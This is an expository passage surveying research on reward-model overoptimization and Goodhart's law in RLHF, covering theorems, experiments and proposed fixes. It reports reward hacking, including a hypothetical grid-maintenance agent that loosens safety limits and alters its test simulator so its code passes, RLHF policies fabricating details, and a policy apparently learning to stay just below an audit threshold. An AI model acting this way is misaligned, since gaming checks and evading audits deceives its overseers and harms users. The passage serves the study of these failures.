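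Their own example is a site that ranks posts. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four amounts, and their squares can't add up to more than 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. The site starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement and 7 units each of diversity and well-being, for a utility of 16. As the robot shifts resources evenly from diversity and well-being to revenue and engagement, utility rises to 20, when all four amounts equal 5, and then falls to 14.1, when diversity and well-being reach zero. The end state is extreme, but utility is only 1.9 lower than at the start.

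Unlimited loss requires a further condition. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that every incomplete proxy is dangerous if, for every level of utility, the set of possible states at least that good is compact, which here means that it includes its boundary and doesn't stretch off to infinity. The robot will then end below any level of utility you name, however low, provided the floor of an ignored attribute is low enough. If the condition fails, the robot can maximize at least one incomplete proxy while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

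To illustrate the condition, suppose welfare at the hospital with 100 units of money is now log x + log y, where x is spending on operations and y is spending on nursing. The official still rewards operations alone.

| Spending on nursing (y) | Proxy reward (x) | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 7.8 |
| 1 | 99 | 4.6 |
| 0.01 | 99.99 | 0.0 |
| 0.000001 | 99.999999 | −9.2 |

Each tenfold cut in nursing lowers welfare by about 2.3, while the proxy gains less each time. The loss is limited only by the smallest amount of nursing the manager can provide. If the two services were perfect substitutes, moving a unit from one to the other would leave welfare unchanged. The manager could then keep moving money without hurting anyone, and the condition would fail.

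"Without limit" therefore means that no single bound on the loss holds for every possible floor. In any particular world the floor is fixed and the loss is finite. The practical harm depends on how bad life is at the floor, and for oxygen or food it is bad enough to be a catastrophe. The theorem also assumes that the proxy never changes and that the robot reaches the maximum.

A proxy can also count everything and still be slightly wrong. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies agents with nearly correct values. In two of its three frameworks, training limits how often the agent and humans disagree. In the third, training guarantees that the agent responds to every attribute that humans care about. That guarantee may not be enough, because in the earlier calculation the hospital lost about 80 percent of the achievable value even though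 nursing still got a tenth of its proper weight.

### Rare answers with enormous scores

A reward model's input is the whole answer, so its flaw is usually a scoring error rather than an omission. As before, X is the true reward and Z is the error, so the proxy reward is X + Z. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (*Catastrophic Goodhart*, 2024) prove that the outcome depends heavily on how often very large errors occur.

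Here, a distribution is heavy-tailed if its probability of exceeding t eventually shrinks more slowly than e^(−at) for every positive a. Normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed. A distribution whose probability of exceeding t is 1/t³ is heavy-tailed, because 1/t³ is eventually larger than any such exponential.

Suppose the base policy's proxy rewards average zero and have this heavy tail. Choose a high threshold t. Now build a new policy that gives answers scoring above t a total probability of 10/t, and otherwise behaves like the base policy. Those answers score at least t and appear with probability 10/t, so they add at least 10 to the average proxy reward. The KL divergence is roughly

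(10/t) · log [ (10/t) / P(score > t) ]

If the tail is heavy, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so its product with 10/t goes to zero as t grows. With an exponential tail, the logarithm grows in proportion to t, and the product stays roughly constant. The table gives the KL divergence needed to add at least 10 to the average score in both cases, including a small correction that the rough formula leaves out.

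| Threshold (t) | Share of answers above it | KL with a heavy tail, 1/t³ | KL with an exponential tail, e^(−t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 nats | 9.7 nats |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 nats | 10.0 nats |

If the proxy reward has a heavy tail, a policy that behaves like the base policy 99.9 percent of the time can raise its average proxy reward by 10 with a KL divergence of only 0.02 nats. The same is true of any larger gain, so a policy can raise its average proxy reward without limit while barely diverging from the base policy. If the proxy reward is normally distributed, raising the average by 10 standard deviations requires a divergence of at least 50 nats.

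If the true reward is light-tailed, however, a small KL divergence permits only a small change in the average true reward. Together, these facts mean that some policies have an enormous proxy reward, almost no KL divergence from the base policy and almost no true improvement. The argument applies to language models because the reward depends only on the finished text, so any reweighting of finished answers corresponds to some way of choosing tokens one at a time.

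The true reward ends up close to its starting value, so the optimization was wasted, but nothing in this argument makes the policy worse than it was at the start. Kwa and colleagues' name for this, "catastrophic Goodhart", is therefore stronger than the result.

The proof also shows only that such policies exist. Many others earn a high penalized reward, and which one training finds depends on the details of reinforcement learning. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that both the proxy reward and the KL divergence would grow, which could allow true reward to improve. They are more pessimistic about training that holds the KL divergence at a fixed target. A policy can vary in the quality of its ordinary answers, how often it exploits an error and how extreme the exploited errors are. If the KL divergence is fixed, making the errors more extreme requires exploiting them less often or lowering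 the quality of ordinary answers. Once the proxy reward is large, most of it comes from the exploited errors, so exploiting them less often would reduce it more than lowering quality would. Kwa and colleagues therefore expect true reward to end near that of the base policy.

### What happens when large errors are vanishingly rare?

Stronger optimization can instead keep increasing the true reward if the error and the true reward are light-tailed and independent, and there is no upper limit to how good an answer can be. Kwa and colleagues prove that under these conditions, the average true reward of the best penalized policy grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens, even though the proxy is still wrong about every answer. The normally distributed errors behind regressional Goodhart are a special case.

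El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart’s law, with an application to value alignment*, study the same question for selection. They keep a top fraction of the options ranked by the proxy and calculate how good those options are. They distinguish a weak effect, in which further selection stops helping, from a strong effect, in which it does harm.

When true quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and errors are exponentially distributed, the average quality of the survivors rises as selection gets stronger and then levels off, close to the maximum if the errors are small. When quality and errors are both normally distributed, it keeps rising. When errors follow a power law and quality lies between 0 and 1, it rises and then falls back towards its level without selection. The table shows this fall for an error that exceeds t with a probability proportional to t^(−2.5), which corresponds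 to one of the plotted cases. The average quality of all the options is 0.5.

| Proxy score needed to survive | How much likelier a perfect option is to survive than a worthless one | Average true quality of the survivors |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 401 times | 0.88 |
| 2 | 5.7 times | 0.64 |
| 10 | 1.3 times | 0.52 |
| 100 | 1.03 times | 0.50 |

At a cut-off of 1.1, a perfect option needs an error of only 0.1 to pass, while a worthless one needs 1.1, so nearly all the options that pass are good. At a cut-off of 100, even a perfect option needs an error of at least 99. Quality then hardly affects the chance of passing, so the options that pass look like a random sample.

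The tail of the error distribution also affects how much optimization is safe. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that with power-law errors it may be harmful to keep less than a fraction √(1/ρ² − 1) of the options, where ρ is the correlation between the proxy and the true goal. For ρ = 0.99 this is about 14 percent, and keeping only the top 1 percent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. With normal errors and ρ = 0.99, their corresponding rule gives a limit of about two in a hundred billion. A correlation of 0.99 measured on ordinary answers is therefore a poor guide to how much optimization is safe unless you also know the tail.

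The power-law rule applies when the true reward has a maximum. If the true reward can instead be extremely high, and such rewards are more common than equally extreme errors, then selecting harder makes the proxy more reliable. So the effect of selecting harder depends on how heavy the error's tail is compared with the true reward's.

### Are the errors of real reward models heavy-tailed?

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a smaller one built on Pythia 1.4B. They could not observe the errors without knowing the true reward, so they looked at the distribution of the scores. A light-tailed score distribution strongly suggests a light-tailed error, although heavy tails in the error and the true reward could in principle cancel.

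Each model scored 30,000 strings of random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The smaller model's scores on random strings and Starling's scores on the Llama texts both looked roughly normally distributed. Starling's scores on random strings were ambiguous, with one outlier that might indicate a heavy tail. The Llama texts are the more relevant test, because reinforcement learning doesn't start from a policy that writes random tokens.

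Sampling rarely finds one-in-a-trillion answers, so the researchers also ran a search that alters a string token by token to raise its score. The best string it found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for Llama's ordinary texts. The probability that Llama would write that string is about e^(−1340). A policy that produced it 1 percent of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama, and its average score would rise by 0.01 × (2.24 − 0.33), or about 0.02, which is too little to make the string worth exploiting at that divergence.

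This is reassuring, but it covers only two models, both now old. The search tried a tiny fraction of the more than 10^2000 possible strings, so it can't rule out a few with enormous scores. Rewards for agents that act in the world may also have heavier tails than scores for short texts. Kwa and colleagues mention stock trading, where profits are heavy-tailed and cutting off the extremes would make an agent ignore the largest gains and losses.

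Reward-model errors that are light-tailed and independent of quality should not lead to overoptimization, yet the 2022 experiment found it in every setting. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors are not independent of quality, and they acknowledge that independence "seems to be violated in practice". They also mention that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavy-tailed errors, unlike the open ones.

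### When the worst answers get the luckiest errors

A method that favors answers purely by their proxy reward, as best-of-n sampling does, can push the average true reward below the base policy's only if the errors depend on quality. If the errors are independent of quality, a better answer is always at least as likely to be favored as a worse one, because it needs a smaller error to reach any given score. The average true reward can then sink back to the base policy's level but not below it, however heavy the errors' tails are.

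That guarantee fails when the errors depend on the true reward, even if they average zero at every level of quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true rewards follow a standard normal distribution. The reward model is exactly right about answers more than one standard deviation from the average, but makes normal errors with a standard deviation of 2 about the rest. Very high scores then come far more often from ordinary answers with large positive errors than from answers of extraordinary quality. Kwa and colleagues give zero as the limit of the average true reward as the required score rises. A direct calculation gives 1, because the better ordinary answers need slightly smaller errors to reach that score. Either way, the gain in true reward levels off at a modest value.

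El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed an example in which the average true reward falls to minus infinity as selection becomes stricter. The proxy's errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of quality, so an engineer who checked its bias and typical error at each level would find nothing wrong. But the worse the option, the thicker the tail of its errors, so stricter selection increasingly picks the worst options.

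The loss can be unlimited only if options can be arbitrarily bad, just as it depended on a low enough floor in the model of omitted goods. The example doesn't show that real reward models behave this way. A test of that would have to check whether the rare, very large overestimates fall on bad answers more often than on good ones. A model trained mostly on sensible text could plausibly be most erratic on nonsense, but neither paper measured this.

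### How much would a designer have to convey?

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how many bits of information about human preferences a proxy objective must contain for an agent optimizing it to be safe. They consider objectives that score outcomes regardless of the actions that led to them, and an agent capable enough to find the best policy for its proxy.

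One end of the safety scale is the best result a designer could expect from a policy that contains no information about the environment or human preferences. For example, a robot run by an untrained neural network would fall over and lie there, achieving nothing but harming nobody. The other end is the result of a highly capable agent pursuing a goal unrelated to what people want, which might rearrange the world into something unrecognizable. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between the two, so in this model the danger comes from capable agents.

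The lower bound on the information is

bits needed ≥ (1 / p) · D(threshold ‖ uninformed level)

Here p is the attainability of the most attainable outcome, meaning the probability that a capable agent seeking that outcome could bring it about, averaged over the environments it might face. D is the KL divergence between two coin flips, one whose probability of heads is the threshold and one whose probability of heads is the uninformed level. The uninformed level is the average performance of the agent with the unrelated goal, plus half its standard deviation.

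Suppose the threshold is 0.5, the uninformed level is 0.01 and the attainability is one in a billion. These numbers are illustrative. Then

D = 0.5 · log₂(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 · log₂(0.5/0.99) ≈ 2.33 bits

and the bound is about 2.3 billion bits.

A simplified version of the argument shows where the billion comes from. Suppose that only 1 percent of outcomes are safe and that all outcomes are divided at random into a billion groups. The agent will be able to reach only one group, and the designer doesn't know which one when writing the proxy. The agent will choose the highest-scoring outcome in that group. For its choice to be safe half the time, the designer has to make the top outcome in every group safe about half the time. Raising that chance from 1 to 50 percent takes 2.33 bits per group, or 2.33 billion bits in total.

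Attainability affects the bound far more than the uninformed level does. Reducing the uninformed level from 0.01 to 0.001 raises the number of bits needed per group only from 2.3 to 4.0, while reducing attainability by a factor of ten raises the bound tenfold.

If each human comparison conveyed a full bit, 2.3 billion comparisons would be needed, whereas InstructGPT's developers collected rankings on about 33,000 prompts. But 2.3 billion bits is only about 290 megabytes. Language models train on far more text than that, and some of it concerns what people value. So at this illustrative number, labeling by hand looks hopeless, but a safe objective is not ruled out. Marklund and colleagues suggest larger numbers for an agent that maintains a company's software: describing a single outcome might take terabytes, and a designer might need millions or billions of alternatives.

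They describe such an agent at a company that runs an electricity grid. Its proxy rewards few outages and code that passes simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when sensor readings cross safety limits, so the agent loosens the limits. It then alters the simulator so that its code still passes the tests, and the risk of a serious blackout rises. A designer could rule out this plan after noticing it, but there are too many such plans to list in advance.

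### Does learning from similar cases help?

The theorem assumes that the desirability of each outcome is independent of all the others, so a learner who found out that a blackout on Monday is bad could infer nothing about an identical blackout on Tuesday. This assumption doesn't hold for any real learner, and Marklund and colleagues acknowledge it as a limitation.

Part of the answer is a second theorem, which groups outcomes into cells. All outcomes in a cell are equally desirable, and a learner who knows the value of one knows the value of all, but the cells remain independent of one another. The bound has the same form but uses the attainability of a whole cell instead of a single outcome. The other part is an argument that similar outcomes tend to be attainable together. If an agent can't reach one outcome in a cell, it probably can't reach the others, in which case grouping outcomes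 doesn't make them easier to attain and the bound stays as large as before.

That last step is reasonable for narrow cells, such as outcomes that differ only in the timing of one log entry. But a broad cell, such as all futures in which the grid keeps running and nobody has tampered with the safety limits, would contain something attainable in nearly every environment. If a capable agent could reach a cell half the time, the bound in the illustrative calculation would fall from 2.3 billion bits to about 5. So the result could be anywhere from trivial to prohibitive, depending on whether broad, recognizable categories contain only acceptable outcomes, which Yudkowsky doubted in the case of smiles.

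The theorem also assumes that whether people like an outcome is unrelated to whether an agent can bring it about, and that the designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns about its environment. Collecting new judgments during training breaks the last assumption.

Marklund and colleagues prove that weak agents fare better, a result they call Goldilocks' Law. For any amount of information, however small, some proxy with no more than that amount gives a better result than the uninformed policy does, under some degree of optimization pressure. The proof uses a proxy made of a small fraction of the true reward plus independent noise. When optimization begins, the true value rises at a rate equal to that fraction multiplied by how much the starting policies vary in quality, so the gain requires some variation.

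This matches the rising part of the measured curves and the large gains from early RLHF. But the proof shows only that a suitable proxy exists, not how high the peak is or when to stop. The theorem also starts from policies that contain no information, whereas the base policy in RLHF has already learned a lot from human writing.

### What should count as catastrophic?

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy abandoned the lower end of their scale in a later paper, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026). That end was what a very capable agent with an unrelated goal would achieve, which depends on facts about the environment that are far from obvious, and a definition shouldn't rely on them. Their new definition uses two reference values.

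The baseline value is what people would get if nobody deployed the agent. Performance below it is harmful, but a robot that knocks over a vase is also below it, so the definition needs a measure of degree. The orthogonal value supplies this. It is the value of a course of events that has nothing to do with human preferences, which they make precise as the simplest probability distribution over events, meaning the one with the shortest computer program, among those independent of what people want. Performance V is then η-catastrophic, for a number η between 0 and 1, if

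V ≤ baseline − η · (baseline − orthogonal)

So η = 0 covers any harm, and η = 1 means that the agent has undone everything that makes the human world better than an arbitrary one.

Their example is the computer game Minecraft, where a player spends a long time building a city. A simple distribution over states would fill every cell of the map with a randomly chosen block, or with air, and either way there would be no buildings. Going from the city to such a state is clearly a catastrophe, though a malicious agent could do worse by building the city the player most detests.

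Marklund and colleagues also calculate the values for a small artificial world, a 48-by-48 grid in which a person has been moving towards a place they like. The orthogonal value is 0 and the baseline value is about 7.8, of which about 4.1 comes from the person's present position and 3.7 from further progress. An agent that froze everything in place would destroy nothing but would still be 0.47-catastrophic, because the definition also counts the loss of progress that would otherwise have happened. They don't say what value of η should cause alarm.

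Other papers define catastrophe differently. Marklund and colleagues note that much earlier theory measured performance against the best possible, which can't distinguish a helpful agent from a harmful one. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* defines a full catastrophe as the worst possible performance, which is closer to what a malicious agent would do than a careless one.

### What a fall below the base policy would show

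In the 2022 experiment, a gold reward of zero is the base policy's average. If best-of-n sampling pushed the gold reward below zero, the loss could no longer fairly be called modest. It would also show that the reward model's errors depend on quality, since independent errors can't push best-of-n below its starting point. That would be evidence for the mechanism that makes unlimited loss possible, but not evidence of unlimited loss.

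The new definition measures harm against having no model at all, and the base policy is itself a deployed agent, so a gold score below the base policy's wouldn't show harm. In the earlier illustration of the fitted formulas, best-of-n reached about −1 at 7.4 nats. If the base policy's answers were worth 3 units more to a reader than no answer, the optimized policy would still be worth 2. If they were worth only half a unit more, the optimized policy would be doing harm. The curves can't distinguish these cases because the gold model's scale doesn't include a score for "no answer". They also lack the orthogonal value, so nobody can calculate η from them.

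The experiment also had low stakes, because the researchers scored the answers and nobody acted on them. A reader who gets a useless reply to a riddle loses a few seconds. Even a complete collapse in gold reward would be closer to a modest loss than to a catastrophe.

A curve that stays well above the base policy doesn't show that agents that can act will avoid catastrophe, either. To place a coding agent on this scale, researchers could give it a copy of a working company's software for a month, then compare the result with the same month under the human staff alone and with a disk full of random data. The agent's average score on separate programming tasks would not measure any of these three outcomes.

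## Can the decline be prevented, or does each fix move the problem?

The theory of edge instantiation predicts that simple repairs will fail, because excluding one bad solution makes another the maximum. Researchers have since tried many ways to stop true quality from falling. A fix can delay the peak in true quality, which lets engineers optimize harder before it declines, or raise the peak, which gives a better policy. It can also remove the fall, so that quality levels off and engineers don't need to know when to stop. Stopping training early avoids the fall but doesn't improve the best available policy.

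### Limiting how hard the policy optimizes

In 2016 the alignment researcher Jessica Taylor proposed replacing the maximizer with a quantilizer, which starts from a distribution of ordinary behavior, such as what people would do if asked to fill a cauldron. It ranks these actions by the proxy reward and draws one at random from the best fraction q, so with q = 0.1 it draws from the best tenth.

A quantilizer discards all but the top-scoring fraction q of actions, which makes each remaining action at most 1/q times as likely as before. The expected amount of any harm therefore rises by at most that factor, including harms nobody thought to measure. If one person in a million would respond to the request by building machines that flood the workplace, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would do so at most once in 100,000 tries. Yudkowsky's satisficing agent had no such protection, because it could accept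 any plan that was good enough, however unusual.

A quantilizer does not remove the decline, as Gans's three-answer example shows. Answer A is common and good, B is common and mediocre, and C is rare and bad but has the highest proxy reward.

| Fraction kept (q) | Probability of A / B / C | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 49% / 49% / 2% | 0.743 |
| 50% | 96% / 0% / 4% | 0.880 |
| 10% | 80% / 0% / 20% | 0.800 |
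| 2% | 0% / 0% / 100% | 0.400 |

In this example, the peak is slightly higher than 0.862, the most a KL penalty can reach. But quality still collapses when q is too small, so whoever chooses q has to know roughly where the peak is.

KL penalties have the same weakness. In the 2022 experiment, a penalty worked like early stopping. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained policies of 1 to 2 billion parameters with an ordinary penalty and found that gold reward leveled off and ended at most 0.10 standard deviations below its peak. In an exploratory run with a penalty one-fifth as strong, gold reward fell by 0.067, compared with at most 0.007 under stronger penalties. The ordinary penalty nearly removed the fall, yet by the end of training 41 to 66 percent of the proxy gain had no matching gain in gold reward.

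A KL penalty compares the probabilities of actions, which can be a poor guide to their consequences. A delivery van that takes one wrong turn onto a closed bridge has changed only one action out of thousands. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw et al., 2024) therefore proposes penalizing changes in how often the policy reaches each situation and takes each action there. It measures these changes with the chi-squared divergence (χ²), the average under the base policy of (new frequency / old frequency − 1)².

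Suppose that the proxy and the true reward have correlation r in the situations the base policy visits, and measure both in standard deviations. Then

true gain ≥ (1/r) · [ proxy gain − √(1 − r²) · √χ² ]

The proxy can be written as r times the true reward plus √(1 − r²) times an error uncorrelated with it. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, no policy can raise the average error by more than √χ² standard deviations, which gives a lower bound on the true reward's gain over the base policy. The bound is zero for the base policy itself, so a policy that maximizes it cannot end up worse than the base policy. This rules out reward hacking, which *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), following Laidlaw and colleagues, defines as a true reward below that of the reference policy. It does not rule out a decline from the peak.

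The chi-squared penalty also prevents policies from exploiting heavy-tailed errors in ways that a KL penalty allows. The earlier policy that gave 1 percent of its probability to answers scoring above 1,000 had a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats, but its chi-squared divergence is about 100,000. The chi-squared divergence grows as the exploited scores become more extreme.

Laidlaw and colleagues found that penalizing visited situations gave a higher true reward than penalizing actions in every environment they tested. Chi-squared often did better than KL and was less sensitive to the penalty's strength. But the guarantee depends on r, which engineers can't calculate without some measure of the true reward.

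### More cautious reward models

Another approach is to make the proxy harder to exploit. Reward models trained from different random seeds make partly different mistakes, so Coste and colleagues trained five on the same data and combined their scores. They tried the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement among the models. In some experiments they mislabeled a quarter of the training comparisons to imitate disagreement among human judges.

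With best-of-n sampling, gold reward did not fall under either cautious rule (taking the lowest score or penalizing disagreement), even at n = 12,500, or about 8.4 nats. Averaging the members' scores still led to a fall when the labels were noisy, because one member that badly overrates an answer can pull up the mean. Final gold reward was about 30 percent higher than with a single reward model when the labels were clean, and about 75 percent higher when they were noisy.

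In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced the decline but eliminated it only with a small KL penalty, which did not noticeably lower quality. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times as strong, and it lowered quality considerably.

All five copies came from the same pretrained network. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five networks and fine-tuned each one five times, mostly on human comparisons. The 25 resulting reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary answers, but two models from different pretraining runs picked different winners from the same 16 answers more than half the time. Ensembles of models from different pretraining runs did better than ensembles of models that differed only in fine-tuning, and both did better than single models.

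Using an ensemble of reward models didn't remove the errors that all its members shared. In one example, every member gave a high score to a long reply that didn't answer the question. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, policies trained for summary quality wrote ones that were too long, and assistants overused formulaic layouts. An ensemble protects against errors that its members don't share, so continued optimization favors the shared ones.

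Taking the lowest score in an ensemble is a simple form of robust optimization, which means choosing the policy that does best under the least favorable plausible reward. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that this is too pessimistic. They instead minimize worst-case regret, where regret is the gap between the chosen policy and the best policy under the same plausible reward.

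In this model, the proxy's absolute errors across all answers to a prompt add up to at most δ. In the worst case, the entire error falls on one answer that has a high proxy reward but that the policy rarely gives, so the best defense is to spread probability over several high-scoring answers. In the three-answer example with δ = 0.1, the optimal policy gives C 60 percent of the time and A 40 percent. Its true quality is 0.60, which is better than the 0.40 from maximizing the proxy but worse than the base policy's 0.743. The exact rule ignores how rarely the base policy gave C. The practical algorithm may do better because it starts from the base policy and only adds a bonus to the rewards of sampled answers.

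The researchers compared methods on a policy with half a billion parameters, using a separate reward model as the gold standard. GRPO, a method related to PPO, scores each answer against others sampled for the same prompt.

| Method | Peak gold reward | Proxy reward at that point | KL at that point (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 | 27 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 | 39 |
| Ensemble, average score | 0.94 | 2.55 | 33 |
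| Ensemble, penalty for disagreement | 1.00 | 2.66 | 36 |
| Worst-case reward | 0.79 | 2.55 | 33 |
| Worst-case regret | 1.43 | 2.53 | 32 |

Minimizing regret raised the peak 13 percent above GRPO's but did not delay it. Wang, Liu and Blanchet note that every method can deteriorate after drifting too far. Their procedure uses a stronger reward model to choose δ and other settings, so some of the gain may come from that extra information.

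The ensembles did worse here than plain PPO, contrary to what Coste and colleagues found. Wang, Du and colleagues also got a poor result when they trained a policy on the lower of two scores from reward models of different model families. The policy's answers grew to 728 tokens, and a judge model preferred them to the starting policy's answers 61.4 percent of the time, compared with 66.6 percent for a policy trained on one reward model.

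### Collecting fresh feedback

Gao and colleagues calculated what their reinforcement-learning formula, R = d(α − β log d), implies if engineers split the optimization into k rounds and retrain the reward model on the policy's latest answers before each one. Suppose each round covers an equal share of the total distance d, and α and β stay constant. Each round then contributes (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and the total is

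R = d(α − β log d) + β · d · log k

The extra term, β·d·log k, is the gain from fresh feedback. With the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.5, optimizing to a distance of 4 gives a gold reward of 1.23 in one round, 2.61 in two and 4.00 in four. With k rounds, the peak is k times as far out and k times as high, because each round can run to its own peak. Gold reward still falls beyond the new peak. The formula must also fail when the rounds become very short, because it implies that the gain at a fixed distance grows without limit as k increases.

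Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi repeated the rounds in 2025, and overoptimization shrank from round to round with diminishing gains, according to a summary by Wang, Du and colleagues. This is compatible with the formula if the total distance stays fixed, because adding a fifth round then helps less than adding a second. If every round instead runs to its own peak, the formula predicts equal gains, which doesn't match the result. A likely reason for the mismatch is that α falls as the policy improves and has less left to gain.

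Wang, Du and colleagues tested a more limited form of fresh feedback, which they call audits. For a random share of answers, they replaced the proxy reward with the gold reward and subtracted a penalty if the proxy had overrated the answer by too much. Auditing 20 percent of answers with small penalties raised the policy's win rate from 66.6 to 71.4 percent. Auditing 2 percent with penalties ten times as large, which kept the expected penalty the same, raised it only to 67.2 percent.

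One partial audit checked only suspicious answers, meaning those that the proxy scored much higher than a reward model from another family did. It had the highest win rate of the partial audits, 73.1 percent. But about 3.7 percent more answers than expected fell just below the audit threshold, compared with 0.1 percent under random audits. If the effect is real, the policy was learning to stay just below the threshold, a small-scale version of the nearest unblocked strategy. The 95 percent interval for the difference barely includes zero, so the evidence is only suggestive.

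### Editing the reward model

The most direct fix is to find a feature that the reward model rewards too much and penalize it. Wang, Du and colleagues tried this with a length penalty. Answers shrank to 152 tokens, but the win rate fell to 60.4 percent.

They also showed how much the choice of reward model affects what a policy learns to exploit. They trained the same starting policy against two reward models, each right on 79.8 percent of held-out comparisons. When trained against the Qwen-based reward model, the policy invented details about nonexistent studies, laws and companies in 97 percent of tests and left 10 percent of ordinary factual questions unanswered. When trained against the Llama-based one, it invented details in only 17 percent of tests but left 67 percent of the questions unanswered. Switching from the Qwen-based reward model to the Llama-based one would therefore have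 reduced fabrication but left many more questions unanswered.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, sought to predict such side effects. Their method samples about 16 answers per prompt from the current policy and scores them with the old and new reward models. For each feature, such as the number of headers, the forecast is

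change in feature ≈ κ · Cov(feature, new score − old score)

The covariance compares answers to the same prompt, and κ is a fitted number that reflects how far training moves the policy. If an edit raises scores more for long answers than for short ones, the policy will write longer answers, even if the edit was only about headers.

To test this, they made eight edited versions of a reward model and an unedited control. The edits raised or lowered the reward for headers and bold text, list markers, closing summaries and lists of resources. They continued training six partly trained policies for 200 steps against each version. They excluded two edits because too many answers reached the length limit. For the other six, the forecast correctly predicted the direction of all 20 changes for which it gave a consistent sign, and it explained 82 percent of the change in formatting and length. A forecast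 based only on the rewards for the listed features explained 50 percent, mostly because it missed the changes in length.

Lowering the proxy's reward for headers, lists and summaries together reduced headers by 1.45 standard deviations and increased length by 1.28. Length also rose after edits that raised the reward for headers, so the increase is not clear evidence that one bias replaced another. Gold reward ended below the control in all six edits, by 0.02 to 0.22 standard deviations. By the end, the gap between proxy and gold reward had widened by an average of 0.118. In an exploratory analysis, changes in the five measured features predicted that the gap would narrow by 0.011, which suggests that the policies were exploiting something other than those features.

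A short trial run would have been misleading. Over steps 20 to 30, the forecast ranked the edits almost correctly by how much they widened the gap, with a rank correlation of 0.94, but over steps 160 to 200 the correlation was −0.77.

Replacing the whole reward model worked much better. Switching from a model trained on 3,000 comparisons to one trained on 80,000 raised gold reward by 0.27 standard deviations and narrowed the gap by 0.38. The benefit did not reverse within 200 steps, though answers still became longer and more heavily formatted.

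These results support a mild form of Yudkowsky's claim. Narrow edits changed the targeted features without improving quality, while more data improved it. However, Wang, Zhang and colleagues designed their edits to measure responses, not to be the best repairs, and several increased a feature's weight in the reward. They also did not check whether a patched failure returned in a more capable system.

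### Which fixes delayed, raised or removed the decline?

| Fix | Delayed the peak? | Raised the peak? | Removed the fall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | No | No | Nearly, by keeping the policy close to its start |
| Chi-squared penalty on visited situations | Not reported | Gave a higher true reward than a penalty on actions | Guarantees only that the policy does not end below the base policy |
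| Ensembles in the work of Coste and colleagues | Yes, beyond the tested range for best-of-n | Yes, with final quality up 30 to 75 percent for best-of-n | Yes for best-of-n, and with a small KL penalty in reinforcement learning |
| Ensembles in the work of Wang, Liu and Blanchet | Later than PPO, earlier than GRPO | No, lower than both | No |
| Worst-case regret | Later than PPO, earlier than GRPO | Yes, by 13 percent over GRPO | No |
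| Repeated feedback | Predicted by the formula | Yes, with diminishing gains | Reduced it |
| Reward model trained on more comparisons | Not measured | Higher gold reward after 200 steps | Not measured |

Removing the fall is the hardest of the three to establish, because every experiment stops at a finite amount of optimization. Best-of-n sampling with the cautious ensembles showed no fall at 8.4 nats, but one could still appear at 20 nats. The disagreement about ensembles also shows that a fix may work with one set of models and data but not another.

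### Would a limit near the base policy work for agents with wider options?

The classical objection concerned agents with far more options than their designers could check. Unlike a list of forbidden actions, Taylor's guarantee covers unforeseen harms, but it is strong only for tasks that ordinary behavior often accomplishes. Suppose only one ordinary attempt in a billion would produce a new drug. To succeed reliably, a quantilizer would have to choose at random from roughly the best billionth of attempts, and its guarantee would then allow any harm to be up to a billion times as likely as in ordinary attempts.

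Long tasks also weaken the guarantee. If a quantilizer with q = 0.1 chooses each step separately, a harmful plan that needs six unusual steps could become a million times as likely as under the base distribution. Applying the limit to whole plans avoids this, but the designers would then need a trustworthy distribution over whole plans, including plans that use tools no person has used before.

The penalty on visited situations has a similar problem with new options. If the base policy never reaches some situation, the ratio of frequencies there is infinite, so the penalty prevents the agent from going there at all. Because the penalty works by narrowing the agent's options, it would stop the agent from flooding the workplace by a method nobody had imagined, but it would also rule out useful methods nobody had imagined.

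A limit of this kind is therefore a good answer for a system meant to do ordinary things somewhat better, which describes most uses of RLHF. The classical objection still applies to an agent that people deploy because it can do what the base policy can't. Wang, Liu and Blanchet similarly object that keeping policies close to a reference can suppress valuable improvement and hide the question of what the objective should be.

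## Do more capable systems still degrade smoothly?

The late-onset claim is that a proxy can look safe on weak systems and fail once a system has more options. The smooth curves that Gao and colleagues published in 2022 seem to count against it, because a gradual decline gives engineers time to stop. But Gao and colleagues warned that their laws "may break down" once models are capable of adversarial effects, in which a policy deliberately manipulates its proxy. They suspected that these effects might come with sudden changes in behavior. Another group had already seen such changes in simulated environments.

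### Sudden drops in four simulators

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) used reinforcement learning to train agents on four simulated tasks: driving some of the cars on a highway, setting social-distancing rules during a COVID outbreak, flying the plane in the Atari game Riverraid, and giving insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes. For each task, they defined a true reward but trained the agents on a flawed substitute.

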